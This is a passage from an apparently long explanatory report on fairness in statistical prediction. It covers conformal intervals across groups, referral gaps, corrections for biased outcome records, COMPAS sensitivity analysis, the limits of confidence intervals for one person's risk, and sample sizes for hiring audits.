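Income is the only task where group-wise lists were at least as equal as pooled lists, and the reason is similar. Group-wise lists contained an average of 7.2 of the 10 income brackets and raised accuracy only from 14.7% to 14.9%, while pooled lists raised it to 20.4%. Group-wise calibration also did not narrow the coverage gap among the five racial groups in that sample.

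Within each task, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with smaller gaps in list length, but less equal under methods with smaller coverage gaps. The researchers therefore advise developers to prioritize equal list lengths and avoid separate cut-offs for protected groups. Each trend is based on only five methods. The trends support using list length as an early warning, but a developer would still need to measure the decisions people make with the lists.

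### Should a wide interval stay wide?

Romano and colleagues, who proposed equalized coverage, would object to making intervals equally wide for the sake of fairness, because doing so would hide where the model needs better data. They note that one group may be harder to predict because developers chose measurements that suited another group. Their ideal is equal coverage and equal widths, achieved through better data or models rather than a different cut-off.

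Their own data on health care use can be used to test both positions. Group-wise cut-offs equalized coverage by giving wider intervals to white people, whose outcomes varied more around the forecast. On the study's logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of outcomes ran from 1.04 below the forecast to 1.59 above it for non-white people, and from 1.25 below to 1.83 above for white people.

Suppose a clinic uses these intervals to reserve enough appointments for each patient, and it forecasts four visits each for a non-white patient and a white patient. The upper end of the interval is about 24 visits for the non-white patient and 30 for the white patient. If the clinic made the intervals equally wide, more than 5% of white patients would need more visits than it had reserved. For this purpose Romano and colleagues are right, and the wider interval protects the group that is harder to predict.

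Now suppose a support programme accepts only people who are almost certain to need at least five visits, so the lower end of their range must be five or more. A non-white person qualifies with a forecast of about 16 visits, but a white person needs a forecast of about 20. White people are now worse off because their use of care is harder to predict. Giving both groups ranges of equal width would remove this difference, but more than 5% of white people would then need fewer visits than the lower end of their range.

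The same interval therefore helps a group in one decision and harms it in another. The programme could avoid the harm without hiding the uncertainty by admitting people based on their forecasts and using the intervals only to plan capacity. This is a better remedy than changing the interval because the harm comes from the admission rule. The case for equal list lengths is strongest where someone has to choose one answer from a list, which is the only setting the trials tested.

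### When a lender acts on the worst end

A person with a thin credit file has borrowed little or only recently, so a lender has few records about them. Suppose two applicants each want to borrow $10,000, and a model forecasts that each will repay $9,000. The 90% interval is ±$600 for the applicant with a long credit history and ±$2,000 for the one who opened a first credit card last year.

If the lender requires the lower end of the range to be at least $8,000, it approves the first applicant, whose range starts at $8,400, and refuses the second, whose range starts at $7,000. The second applicant would need a forecast of full repayment, $10,000, to be approved. The refusal also keeps that applicant's credit history short, because there is no new loan to add to it.

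Even if both intervals have exactly 90% coverage and the lender applies the same rule to everyone, a group in which thin files are more common will be refused more often at the same forecast. A large lender gains little from acting on the worst end of the interval. If its forecasts are right on average and one borrower's default does not make another's more likely, a thousand loans of either kind will bring in an average of about $9,000 per loan. Acting on the worst end makes more sense when a single bad outcome is catastrophic, as with the dose of a dangerous drug.

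### When unclear cases go to a human

An organisation can refer uncertain cases to a person instead of refusing them. In selective classification, the model decides only the cases that seem clear. With a yes-or-no outcome, a case is decided automatically if its prediction set contains one answer and goes to a reviewer if the set contains both. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (Tasar, 2025) uses the term "deferral gap" for the difference between groups in the share of cases referred.

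The gap in referrals between groups is the list-length gap in another form. Cases with both answers in their set are referred. If no set is empty, the average set size is therefore 1 plus the share of cases referred. A group that averages 1.3 answers has 30% of its cases referred, so equalizing average set size across groups also equalizes their referral rates.

Tasar compared pooled and group-wise cut-offs on six standard datasets, with five types of model and 100 random repetitions. The table shows the gaps between two groups, in percentage points.

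| Dataset | Coverage gap, pooled | Coverage gap, group-wise | Deferral gap, pooled | Deferral gap, group-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Adult (income) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
| Bank Marketing | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 1.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| German Credit | 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 24.7 |
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 7.7 |

Group-wise calibration widened the deferral gap on every dataset. On German Credit, it deferred decisions for 39.1% of one sex and 14.4% of the other. Its effect on coverage was much less consistent, with the coverage gap shrinking on only two datasets and growing on three. Tasar reports that this gap fell by 26% on average, but a simple average of the six rows fell only from 2.4 to 2.2 points. Small calibration sets probably explain much of this inconsistency. German Credit has only 1,000 people, and the cut-offs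 for both sexes are based on a tenth of them.

Tasar also tried cut-offs between the pooled and group-wise values. The deferral gap grew steadily as the cut-offs moved towards the group-wise values, and no setting minimised both gaps. These intermediate cut-offs lack a formal coverage guarantee.

Different base rates alone are not enough to cause the conflict, although the paper attributes it to them and gives a proof that holds under certain conditions. Suppose 30% of one group and 70% of another will repay, and the model's scores for the second group are a mirror image of those for the first. Both groups are then equally hard to predict, so a single cut-off gives them equal coverage and equal referrals. As in Gao and colleagues' theorems, the conflict arises when one group is harder to predict than the other.

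Referral to a human reviewer can help or harm people. The reviewer may catch the model's mistakes, but a loan applicant can miss a promotional interest rate while waiting, and a job candidate can lose the position to someone whose application went through automatically. Tasar did not observe real reviewers, and in the main simulations assumed that reviewers were equally accurate for both groups. In a variation where simulated reviewers were right 85% of the time for the group with more referrals and 95% for the other, group-wise calibration could increase the difference in final accuracy between the groups by a factor of up to 2.2.

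The deferral gap also depends on choices unrelated to fairness methods. Broden, Simson and Kern (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, used German administrative records to predict which job seekers would be unemployed for more than a year. They built 900 versions of the model that differed in details such as algorithm type and amount of training data. The average prediction set contained 1.11 to 1.33 answers across versions, so a job centre that referred unclear cases to a caseworker would refer between 11% and 33% of people.

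Non-German job seekers did not generally have more unclear cases in this task, although the share of unclear cases among them varied widely between versions. However, median coverage across the versions was 88.6% for non-German women, below the 90% target, compared with 92.7% for non-German men and 91.1% for non-Germans as a whole. Models built from many decision trees gave smaller sets but tended to have lower coverage for non-German women. A job centre that chose its model to minimise referrals could therefore make more automatic mistakes about these women.

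### Confident mistakes

Referring unclear cases can reduce errors in every group and still widen the gap between their error rates. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 cases as clear in each of two groups. Among clear cases, it is wrong 5% of the time in group A and 15% in group B. Among unclear cases, it is wrong 40% of the time in both.

| Error rate of the model's decisions | Group A | Group B | Difference |
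|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 12% | 20% | 8 points |
| Model decides only clear cases | 5% | 15% | 10 points |

Both groups have fewer errors when the model refers the unclear cases, but group B's error rate goes from less than twice group A's to three times group A's. Broden and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar effects when decision policies ignored group differences in uncertainty.

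Biased records can cause this kind of confident mistake. The hospital in the earlier example records only two thirds of the care group B needs, which narrows group B's 90% intervals to ±2.2 days, compared with ±3.3 for group A. If staff manually review every patient whose interval is wider than ±3 days, they will review everyone in group A, whose records are accurate, and nobody in group B.

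## Can biased outcomes be corrected or allowed for?

The hospital cannot correct group B's intervals using its records alone, so it needs outside information. A better measure of need would help most, followed by knowledge of how often the records are wrong. Without either, the hospital can assume that the true outcomes meet a fairness condition, or make the weaker assumption that the bias stays within a limit.

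### Checking a few patients properly

If a better measure exists for everyone, the developer can predict that instead, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they replaced medical costs with chronic conditions. Often the better measure is too expensive to collect for every patient. But the hospital might pay a nurse to assess how many days of care 99 randomly chosen patients in group B needed, and use the results to recalibrate the intervals:

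1. Keep the existing model, and subtract its forecast from the assessed need of each of the 99 patients.
2. Sort the differences from the most negative to the most positive.
3. For a new patient in group B, report a range from the forecast plus the 5th difference to the forecast plus the 95th.

The 99 differences create 100 gaps, and the range spans 90 of them, so by the usual ranking argument it contains her need with 90% probability. In the earlier example, the records missed 3 days of each patient's need and the model's errors had a standard deviation of 2 days, so the new range would run from about 0.3 days below the forecast to 6.3 days above it, instead of 3.3 days either side. It is as wide as the old range but sits 3 days higher, which corrects for the days missing from the records.

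The method works with as few as 19 assessed patients, but coverage then typically varies by 6 or 7 percentage points from sample to sample, compared with 3 points with 99 patients. The hospital must choose the patients at random, because those whose doctors ask for an assessment may differ from the rest. It also needs a separate sample for every group whose records may have a different bias.

### Correcting for known error rates

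*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, by Sesia, Wang and Tong, gives a method for combining a small checked sample with a large set of flawed records. The method applies to categorical outcomes and uses a separate cut-off for each category.

For an answer k and a cut-off t, let F*ₖ(t) be the share of people whose true answer is k and whose prediction sets include k. Let Fₖ(t) be the same share among people whose recorded answer is k. The difference is the "coverage inflation factor":

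Δₖ(t) = F*ₖ(t) − Fₖ(t)

Ordinary calibration sets Fₖ to about 1 − α. Sesia and colleagues prove that coverage for people whose true answer is k is then at least 1 − α plus the average value of Δₖ at the chosen cut-off. Without ties, coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(nₖ + 1), where nₖ is the number of calibration cases recorded as k. Coverage is too high when Δₖ is positive and too low when it is negative.

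Suppose a court wants 90% coverage, police make no false arrests, and 20% of the defendants without a new arrest reoffended. The prediction sets include "will not reoffend" for 95% of the defendants who did not reoffend and 70% of those who reoffended without being arrested. Coverage measured on the records of defendants without a new arrest is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the court's target. True coverage for defendants who did not reoffend is 95%, so the factor is +5 points and the sets are larger than they need to be.

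The factor can also be negative. Suppose police catch half of all reoffenders, mostly people with long criminal records. If the sets include "will reoffend" for 90% of those caught but only 50% of those not caught, coverage among all reoffenders is 70%, and the factor is −20 points.

To calculate the factor from flawed records, Sesia and colleagues assume that recording errors depend only on the true answer and not on anything else about the person. Arrested reoffenders are then a random sample of all reoffenders. In the first example, the court would see "will not reoffend" in 70% of their sets and could infer the same figure for the hidden ones. If h is the share of people without an arrest who reoffended, and G is the 70%, the factor is

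Δ = h/(1 − h) × (F − G) = 0.25 × (90% − 70%) = 5 points

The court can therefore lower the cut-off. If F is 84% and G is 60% at the new cut-off, the factor is 6 points and true coverage is 90%. The full method handles any number of answers. It also adds a safety margin to guarantee the stated coverage, and this margin shrinks as the calibration set grows.

We can use the small checked sample to calculate h, the share of people without a recorded arrest who did reoffend. Suppose a classifier flags 25% of people in the sample who did not reoffend and 65% of those who did. If it flags 33% of everyone without a recorded arrest, h must be 20%, because 33% is a fifth of the way from 25% to 65%.

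Sesia and colleagues tested this on photographs with about 5% wrong labels. They estimated the error rate from a sample with checked labels, a tenth the size of the calibration set. Their method brought coverage down closer to 90% and gave smaller sets than ordinary calibration. A more cautious version needs only a range for the error rates, but in simulations it made the sets clearly smaller only when the checked sample was large.

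The assumption about errors is restrictive because it rules out the second example, where police mostly miss people who look low-risk. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) makes the same assumption and acknowledges that in a more general model the errors would also depend on a person's features. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods produces such errors.

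### Who could supply the error rates for each group?

Error rates are sometimes known because someone added the errors deliberately. Penso, Goldberger and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy*, consider patients who want to hide their diagnoses from the company that calibrates a model. Each patient's device replaces the diagnosis, with probability β, by one drawn at random from all K possibilities. A random diagnosis falls inside a prediction set with a probability equal to the set's length divided by K, so

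recorded coverage = (1 − β) × true coverage + β × (average set length)/K

With β = 10%, ten possible diagnoses and sets that contain two on average, recorded coverage of 90% means true coverage of (0.90 − 0.02)/0.90, or about 98%. The company knows β, so it can solve for the cut-off that gives true coverage of 90%. If the sets contained 9.5 diagnoses on average, true coverage would be slightly too low, at 89%. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that, when cases arrive one at a time, true coverage goes from too high to too low as the average set size passes K(1 − α), which is nine diagnoses here.

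*Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* makes a similar correction for numerical outcomes. Its intervals were nearly as short as those from clean calibration data, even when the researchers had to estimate the size of the noise.

The privacy software treats everyone alike, so it creates no label bias. The error rate caused by discrimination is rarely known, and a court would need a separate rate for each group. It could estimate these rates by checking a sample from each group or using surveys in which people report their own offences. The comparison of Florida drivers' speeds with their citations shows that an outside measurement can also work, but such data are rare.

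Fogliato and colleagues tried to estimate the share of reoffenders that police miss from the COMPAS data alone. They first assumed that this share is the same throughout each racial group, and that each group contains some people who are certain to reoffend. If the highest recorded risk in a group is 87%, police must then be missing 13% of its reoffenders. Depending on the model, this gave 12% to 18% for white defendants and 7% to 12% for black defendants. When they assumed instead that every defendant was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, the estimates rose to about 55% and 43%. They consider the assumptions unlikely to hold. The first method also cannot distinguish a group whose offences go unrecorded from one with no very high-risk members.

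### Assuming that the true outcomes are fair

A developer who doesn't have error rates can instead make an assumption about the true outcomes. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that these outcomes satisfy a fairness condition, for example that two groups contain equal shares of good employees. They also assume that the managers who rated the employees stayed as close to the truth as their bias allowed. Under a standard measure of closeness, the bias then changes the odds of a good rating by the same factor for everyone in the same group.

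Suppose managers rate half of group A as good but only 30 of the 90 people in group B, whose files all look the same. The odds of a good rating are 1 to 1 in group A and 1 to 2 in group B. The developer gives every good rating in group B twice the weight of a poor one, which makes the weighted odds equal without changing any rating. When files differ, the method finds the weight by repeatedly training a model, comparing the groups and adjusting the weight.

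The assumed form of the bias matters as much as its size. If the managers halved everyone's odds, an employee in group B with a 45% chance of a good rating has a true chance of 62%. If they instead overlooked half of all good employees, the true chance is 90%.

On five standard datasets, the method usually reduced the gaps between groups more than competing methods. It also made more errors than an uncorrected model. For example, when predicting income with equal rates for each group, its error rate was 16.5%, compared with 14.2% for the uncorrected model. But those errors are measured against the recorded outcomes, so they cannot show whether the predictions moved closer to the truth.

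A test on handwritten digits is more informative because the true labels are known. Jiang and Nachum relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". An uncorrected model identified 88.2% of new digits correctly, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. However, they had set a target for their method that 10% of its predictions should be "2", which matched the true share. An employer has no equally reliable figure for the share of good employees in each group.

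Blum and Stangl prove that a fairness requirement can sometimes lead a developer back to the best possible rule. In the following example, managers record a random two thirds of group B's successes as failures.

| | Group A | Group B, true | Group B, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule accepts, person succeeds | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| Best rule accepts, person fails | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Best rule rejects, person would succeed | 100 | 30 | 10 |
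| Best rule rejects, person would fail | 200 | 60 | 80 |

According to the records, the best rule makes 80 mistakes in group B, while rejecting everyone makes only 30. A developer who minimises recorded errors will therefore reject all of group B.

Suppose the developer must also satisfy equal opportunity, which means accepting the same share of recorded successes in each group. The best rule does this because the managers overlooked successes at random. It accepts 200 of 300 recorded successes in group A and 20 of 30 in group B. Rejecting everyone in group B would now require rejecting everyone in group A too, which would produce 330 recorded mistakes. The best rule produces 280, so the developer chooses it.

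This works only if group B is small enough. If it were as large as group A, the best rule would make about 467 recorded mistakes, more than the 400 from rejecting everyone. The proof also assumes that the best rule accepts equal shares of both groups and is wrong equally often in each. Finally, it assumes that managers overlook successes at random. If they mainly overlook the successes of people with unusual careers, the recorded successes are no longer a fair sample.

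Whether other requirements work depends on the type of bias. Equalized odds also requires the rule to accept the same share of recorded failures in each group. This excludes the best rule, which accepts 100 of 300 in group A but 70 of 150 in group B. If the overlooked successes were missing from the data instead of mislabelled, the best rule would satisfy equalized odds. But a requirement of equal acceptance rates would exclude it, because it would accept half of group A and only 42% of the people left in group B's data.

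Two biases can also hide each other. Suppose 30 of 120 people succeed, but managers record half the successes as failures, and two thirds of the true failures drop out of the data. The records then show 15 successes among 60 people. The recorded success rate is 25%, the same as the true rate, so a developer who compares success rates sees nothing to correct.

### Predicting for a less unfair world

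Accurate records can also describe an unfair situation. At a news organisation that is hostile to women, a woman may be less likely to succeed than an equally talented man. In *From the Real Towards the Ideal*, Dwork, Reingold and Rothblum (2023) ask when a developer can use only outcomes from this world to predict how people would do in a better one.

Someone must first choose a corrective transformation, a formula that converts each person's real chance of success into their chance in the better world. But the data show only whether each person succeeded, not what their chance was. If half the women in a dataset succeed, each may have had a 50% chance, or half may have been certain to succeed and half certain to fail. When each woman appears only once, no computation can distinguish the two cases.

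| Average chance for women in the better world | Everyone has a 50% chance | Half are certain to succeed, half to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Add 20 points, up to a maximum of 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Move everyone a fifth of the way to 100% | 60% | 60% |

Only the second formula gives the same answer in both cases, so no developer can learn the first from the data. Dwork and colleagues prove that such agreement is the general test. A developer can learn scores calibrated to the better world, across many overlapping groups, only if the formula's average results stay about the same when a coin toss replaces each person's chance with 0% or 100%.

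The second formula equalises success rates if 60% of men and 50% of women succeed. Its general form changes a woman's chance of success from p to a + (1 − a)p, where a is the gap between the two rates divided by women's failure rate, here 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To predict these adjusted chances, the developer can change a random fifth of women's recorded failures to successes and then train a multicalibrated model on the altered data.

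The theorem does not help decide which better world to aim for, and nobody can check the scores against outcomes from a world that doesn't exist. If the news organisation hires women with a score of 60% but stays hostile to them, only 50% will succeed. The score makes sense as a forecast only if the employer also changes the working conditions. An employer who doesn't change them could still use the score to decide whom to hire, but would accept a lower success rate for the sake of fairness.

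### How much bias would overturn a finding?

Sensitivity analysis requires less knowledge because researchers calculate how large the bias would have to be to change a conclusion, rather than estimating the bias itself. Fogliato and colleagues did this for the finding that COMPAS was calibrated by race. They assumed that police had recorded all reoffending by black defendants but missed some by white defendants, and tried every possible distribution of the missed reoffenders across the scores.

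If hidden reoffenders made up 4% of white defendants, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration for reoffending. At about 7%, it would fail however the hidden reoffenders were distributed. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if they all scored 8. When the researchers capped the hidden share at about a tenth of the reoffenders at each score, the number needed rose only to 30.

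At the 12% hidden share that would equalise reoffending rates, the researchers' formulas give the following ranges for white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, 12% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 4% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Flags that are correct | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Both error rates would differ between the groups even if the groups reoffended at equal rates. The gap in false positive rates would be wider than in the records if COMPAS had flagged more than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates would be wider if it had flagged fewer than 52%. At least one gap would therefore be wider whatever share it had flagged, and both would be wider if the share was between 23% and 52%. This weakens the argument that COMPAS's error rates differ only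 because the groups reoffend at different rates, since unequal policing could have produced the difference in recorded rates.

The ranges are wide because the method assumes little. With 12% hidden, the chance that COMPAS correctly ranks a random pair of white defendants, one who reoffended and one who did not, could be anywhere from 51% to 84%. It would reach those extremes only if the hidden reoffenders all had the highest scores or all had the lowest. Simulations by Fogliato and colleagues suggest that their scores would usually be more spread out, and studies of self-reported offending could help narrow the ranges.

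The same analysis can undermine a finding of bias. Using Pennsylvania sentencing records, the researchers built a score that overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. The score could still be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders, about 3%, had reoffended without being rearrested. They would make up 6.9% of all white reoffenders. If the state lowered white offenders' scores to match their rearrest rate, it could introduce a bias against black offenders while appearing to remove one against white offenders.

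### An interval that allows for the bias

The same reasoning can produce a prediction interval that covers patients' true need at least as often as it claims to. Suppose the hospital knows only that its records miss between 0 and 3 days of the care each patient in group B needs. Its 90% interval for recorded days is f ± 3.29, where f is the forecast. Whenever that interval contains a patient's recorded days, her need must lie between f − 3.29 and f + 6.29, because she needs at least the recorded number of days and at most 3 more. The wider range therefore contains her need at least 90% of the time.

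This argument does not require normally distributed errors or the same bias for every patient. If the errors are normal and the records miss either 0 days for every patient or 3 days for every patient, the longer range covers about 95% of patients. A shorter range, from 2.6 days below the forecast to 5.6 above, would cover 90% in both cases. But if the records miss 3 days for patients whose recorded days exceed the forecast and none for the others, the shorter range would cover only 81% of patients, while the longer one would still cover 90%.

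| What the hospital has | Range around the forecast | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, 0 to 3 days missing | −3.29 to +6.29 | 9.6 days |
| Better model with half the error | −1.65 to +4.65 | 6.3 days |
| Perfect forecasts of recorded days | 0 to +3 | 3.0 days |
| Current model, 2 to 3 days missing | −1.29 to +6.29 | 7.6 days |

More records of the same kind may improve the model, but they cannot remove the extra 3 days. Only information about the bias can do that, such as an audit showing that the records always miss at least 2 days (the last row).

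Confidence intervals can be widened in a similar way. With 100 patients, the hospital's interval for the rate of emergency admissions ran from 21% to 39%. If up to a third of emergencies never led to an admission, the true rate could be up to 1.5 times the recorded rate, so the widened interval runs from 21% to 58%. With 10,000 patients it runs from 29% to 46%, which, unlike the ordinary interval, still contains the true rate of 45%.

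These ranges are reliable only if the bias stays within the assumed limit. If the hospital allows for 3 missing days but the records miss 5, coverage of need falls to 74%. A wider range also does not change how a programme treats group B if the programme admits patients only when the lower end of their range is high enough, because only the upper end has moved.

### Why a correction can be disputed

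Nobody can test the assumption that each of these methods depends on using the records alone. If the hospital moves group B's intervals up by 3 days but the records were right, the new intervals contain patients' actual need only 56% of the time, no better than the uncorrected intervals do when the records understate need by 3 days. The wider range avoids this risk by covering both possibilities, but it is less informative.

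People may also object to a correction that is right on average. Suppose 39% of white defendants are rearrested and another 12% reoffend without being rearrested, for a true rate of 51%. A court that assumes police miss the same share of reoffenders at every risk level would multiply white defendants' scores by 51/39, which raises a score of 30% to 39%. If the cut-off for detention is 35%, a white defendant could be detained because police failed to arrest other people. Without the correction, though, a black defendant with a score of 36% would be detained while a white defendant with a true risk of 39% went free.

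Jiang and Nachum warn that a court could regard changing the recorded outcomes as training a model on falsified data. They present their own method as safer because it weights the records without changing them. However, their main theorem shows that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the assumed true outcomes, with some kinds of people counted more heavily than others. Someone who objects to the effect of changing the records would therefore have the same reason to object to weighting them.

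## How far can a court, regulator or auditor rely on a confidence interval?

A hospital that doubts its records can check some patients itself, but a judge or regulator usually gets a finished estimate with a confidence interval and has to decide how much to rely on it. The estimate may be one person's risk, such as a defendant's 30% chance of rearrest, or a difference between groups, such as a gap in hiring rates.

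### The dispute over one offender's risk

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide sorts violent offenders into nine categories of rising risk. Its data cover 618 offenders, of whom 192 committed another violent act within ten years. In the fifth category, 35% of 116 offenders did so, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 27% to 44%.

In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke asked how wide the margin would be for a single member of a category. They used Wilson's formula for the interval around a share p observed in n people, with z = 1.96:

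[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 116 and a proportion of 35%, the confidence interval is 27% to 44%. Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the proportion at 35%, set n to 1, and got 3% to 91%. The intervals were similarly wide in every category, so they concluded that the scores were virtually meaningless for individuals. In *Authors' reply* (2007), they defend asking how precise the scores are for individuals by pointing out that tests built from group data are used in life-and-death decisions about individuals.

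*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) explains why the calculation is wrong, though the question is reasonable. If researchers observe one person, the share who reoffend is 0% or 100%, never 35%. Wilson's formula then gives a range of 0% to 79% if that person does not reoffend and 21% to 100% if they do. If the true risk is 20%, only the first range contains it, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. More fundamentally, n is the number of people whose outcomes the researchers have seen. Changing it alters how precisely they know the group's rate but does not turn that rate into one member's risk.

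Imrey and Dawid call the rate among people with the same score an "individualized" risk, and reserve "individual" risk for a person's own chance. Suppose everyone in one population has a 60% chance of reoffending. In a second population, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If researchers pick two people at random from either population, there is a 36% chance that both reoffend, a 48% chance that only one does, and a 16% chance that neither does. A larger sample would not distinguish the two populations, because every possible set of outcomes would still be equally likely in both.

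Observing the same people repeatedly would distinguish the two populations. Over five equal periods, each person in the second population would have the same result all five times, compared with about 9% of people in the first. But a court cannot release the same defendant five times under the same conditions.

The example also shows that a very wide interval is not necessarily a cautious one. If 35% of a category are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to, each person's risk is either 100% or 0%, and both values fall outside the range from 3% to 91%.

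In *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates*, Hart and Cooke (2013) tried again to calculate intervals for individuals' risk, using logistic regression, a standard method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, on data from 90 sex offenders. Imrey and Dawid reply that these are confidence intervals for the average risk of everyone with the same score, so they would shrink with more data.

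They also argue that the original group intervals were wider than necessary, because Hart and colleagues calculated each one without using the steady rise in risk from one category to the next. A model that uses this trend separates five levels of risk instead of three on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, and four instead of two on Static-99, a risk test for sexual offenders.

Imrey and Dawid are right about the statistics, but part of the original concern still holds. A narrow interval for a group does not show how much its members differ, and these data cannot provide a valid interval for any one member. Imrey and Dawid take no position on whether courts should use such tests, but they point out that predictions can bring large collective benefits without being accurate for each person, as they have in medicine.

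### Why more data cannot settle one person's chance

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that without further assumptions, even a better model and a much larger database cannot precisely determine each defendant's chance. Her proof covers methods whose intervals contain a new person's true chance, P(Y = 1 | X), at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. The defendants' files are detailed enough that no two are likely to be identical.

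Suppose everyone's chance of rearrest is 30%.

1. The data would look the same if 30% of people were certain to be rearrested and 70% were certain not to be, because each file appears only once.
2. The method has to work in that second case too. Each person's true chance is then 0% or 100%, so at least 95% of the intervals must contain whichever of the two matches the person's outcome.
3. An interval that includes 0% but not 100% is right for 70% of people. To be right 95% of the time, at least five intervals in six must include both ends, since 5/6 + 1/6 × 70% = 95%.
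4. The method cannot tell the two cases apart, so its intervals are just as long when everyone's chance really is 30%.

The full proof also covers cases between these two extremes. If everyone has the same chance t, which is above α but no more than 50%, the average length of the intervals must be at least

1 − α/(2t)

For a 95% interval and a chance of 30%, the minimum width is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 92 percentage points, regardless of sample size. The minimum is smaller when outcomes are easy to predict. If everyone's chance is 2%, a related formula, t/(2α), where t is the chance and α is 0.05, gives 20 points. Barber constructs a method that approaches the minimum when the developer has plenty of data and a good model.

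A developer can get a narrower interval by assuming, for example, that people with similar files have similar chances. The theorem also does not apply to broad categories that many people share. Researchers can estimate the rearrest rate in each of nine categories as precisely as their sample allows, but that rate describes the category as a whole. A narrow margin around "this defendant's probability" therefore either describes a group or is only as reliable as an assumption about how people resemble each other.

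### What "30%, plus or minus 5" tells a judge

If an expert finds that 96 of 320 earlier defendants with the same score were rearrested, the estimated rearrest rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the sample is representative, this is good evidence that the average rate for people with that score is between 25% and 35%. This helps with planning, because a court that releases 1,000 such people can expect roughly 240 to 360 rearrests.

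The judge cannot conclude that this defendant's own chance of rearrest is between 25% and 35%. As Hu argues in discussing reference classes, another equally sensible comparison group could give a different rate. The judge also cannot use the interval to predict reliably whether he will be rearrested. To be right 95% of the time, prediction sets for people like him would have to include both "rearrested" and "not rearrested" in most cases.

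Biased records can make even the group interval misleading. If police arrest only two thirds of the reoffenders with this score, the true rate is 45%, which is outside the expert's interval. This is the same problem as the hospital's missed emergencies. If earlier judges detained the riskiest people with this score, the 320 people are also a poor guide to what would happen if the court released everyone.

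A judge needs to know which outcome the expert counted, who was in the sample, and whose outcomes are missing. Reducing the margin of error from 5 points to 1 would not provide this information.

### An interval around a gap between groups

Suppose an auditor checks an employer's screening software. It selects 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 12 of 30 in group B. Group B's selection rate is 0.8 times group A's, and the gap is 10 percentage points. The 95% margin for the gap is

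1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/30) = 20 points

| | Small audit | Ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 50 of 100 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Group B selected | 12 of 30 | 120 of 300 |
| Gap in selection rates | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% interval for the gap | −10 to 30 points | 4 to 16 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.49 to 1.29 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

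Most of the uncertainty in the small audit comes from having only 30 people in group B. Adding more applicants from group A, however many, would not cut the margin below about 18 points.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the test that American auditors have commonly used. It flags a disparity if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant, meaning that z is at least 1.96:

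z = (s_A − s_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate. The small audit has a z of 0.96 and the large one 3.04. The ratio is exactly 0.8 in both, so neither is flagged, but one fewer selection from group B would flag the large audit. In the small audit, the employer could select as few as 9 of the 30 applicants in group B, a ratio of 0.6, and still pass with a z of 1.93.

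A pass in a small audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness. If the software's true gap is 10 points, an audit of this size will find a statistically significant gap only about 16% of the time, while the larger one will find it 87% of the time. An auditor who wants to show that a gap is small should choose a tolerance in advance and check that the whole interval falls within it. For a tolerance of 5 points, this would take about 17 times as many applicants as the small audit had, even if the measured gap were zero.

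A large audit can also be wrong because the ratings it relies on are biased. Suppose managers rated 5,000 employees in each group as good, and the software recommends 80% of them in both. The measured gap is zero, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. Suppose managers also overlooked 5,000 good employees in group B, and the software learned the same pattern and recommends only 40% of those. It then recommends 60% of all the good employees in group B. If the ratings for group A are right, the true gap is 20 points, far outside the audit's interval. Auditors can use sensitivity analysis, but not a larger sample, to show how much bias of this kind would change the finding.

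### Getting more out of a few known outcomes

Comparing error rates takes more data than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) repeatedly drew samples of 50, 100 or 200 cases with known outcomes from standard datasets. They estimated the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom a model correctly flags. Many estimates were two or three times too large, and a sizeable share had the wrong sign, so the wrong group appeared disadvantaged.

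In one simulation, the smaller group made up 20% of people, 20% of each group had the outcome, and the true positive rates were 95% and 90%. To have a 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point, an auditor would need at least 96,000 cases with known outcomes. Only 4% of those cases, or 3,840, would be people from the smaller group who had the outcome. The German Credit test set in the same paper has 334 people in total.

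Ji and colleagues reduce the error by also using people whose outcomes nobody knows:

1. Use the few known outcomes to fit a calibration curve for each group, which converts the model's scores into probabilities.
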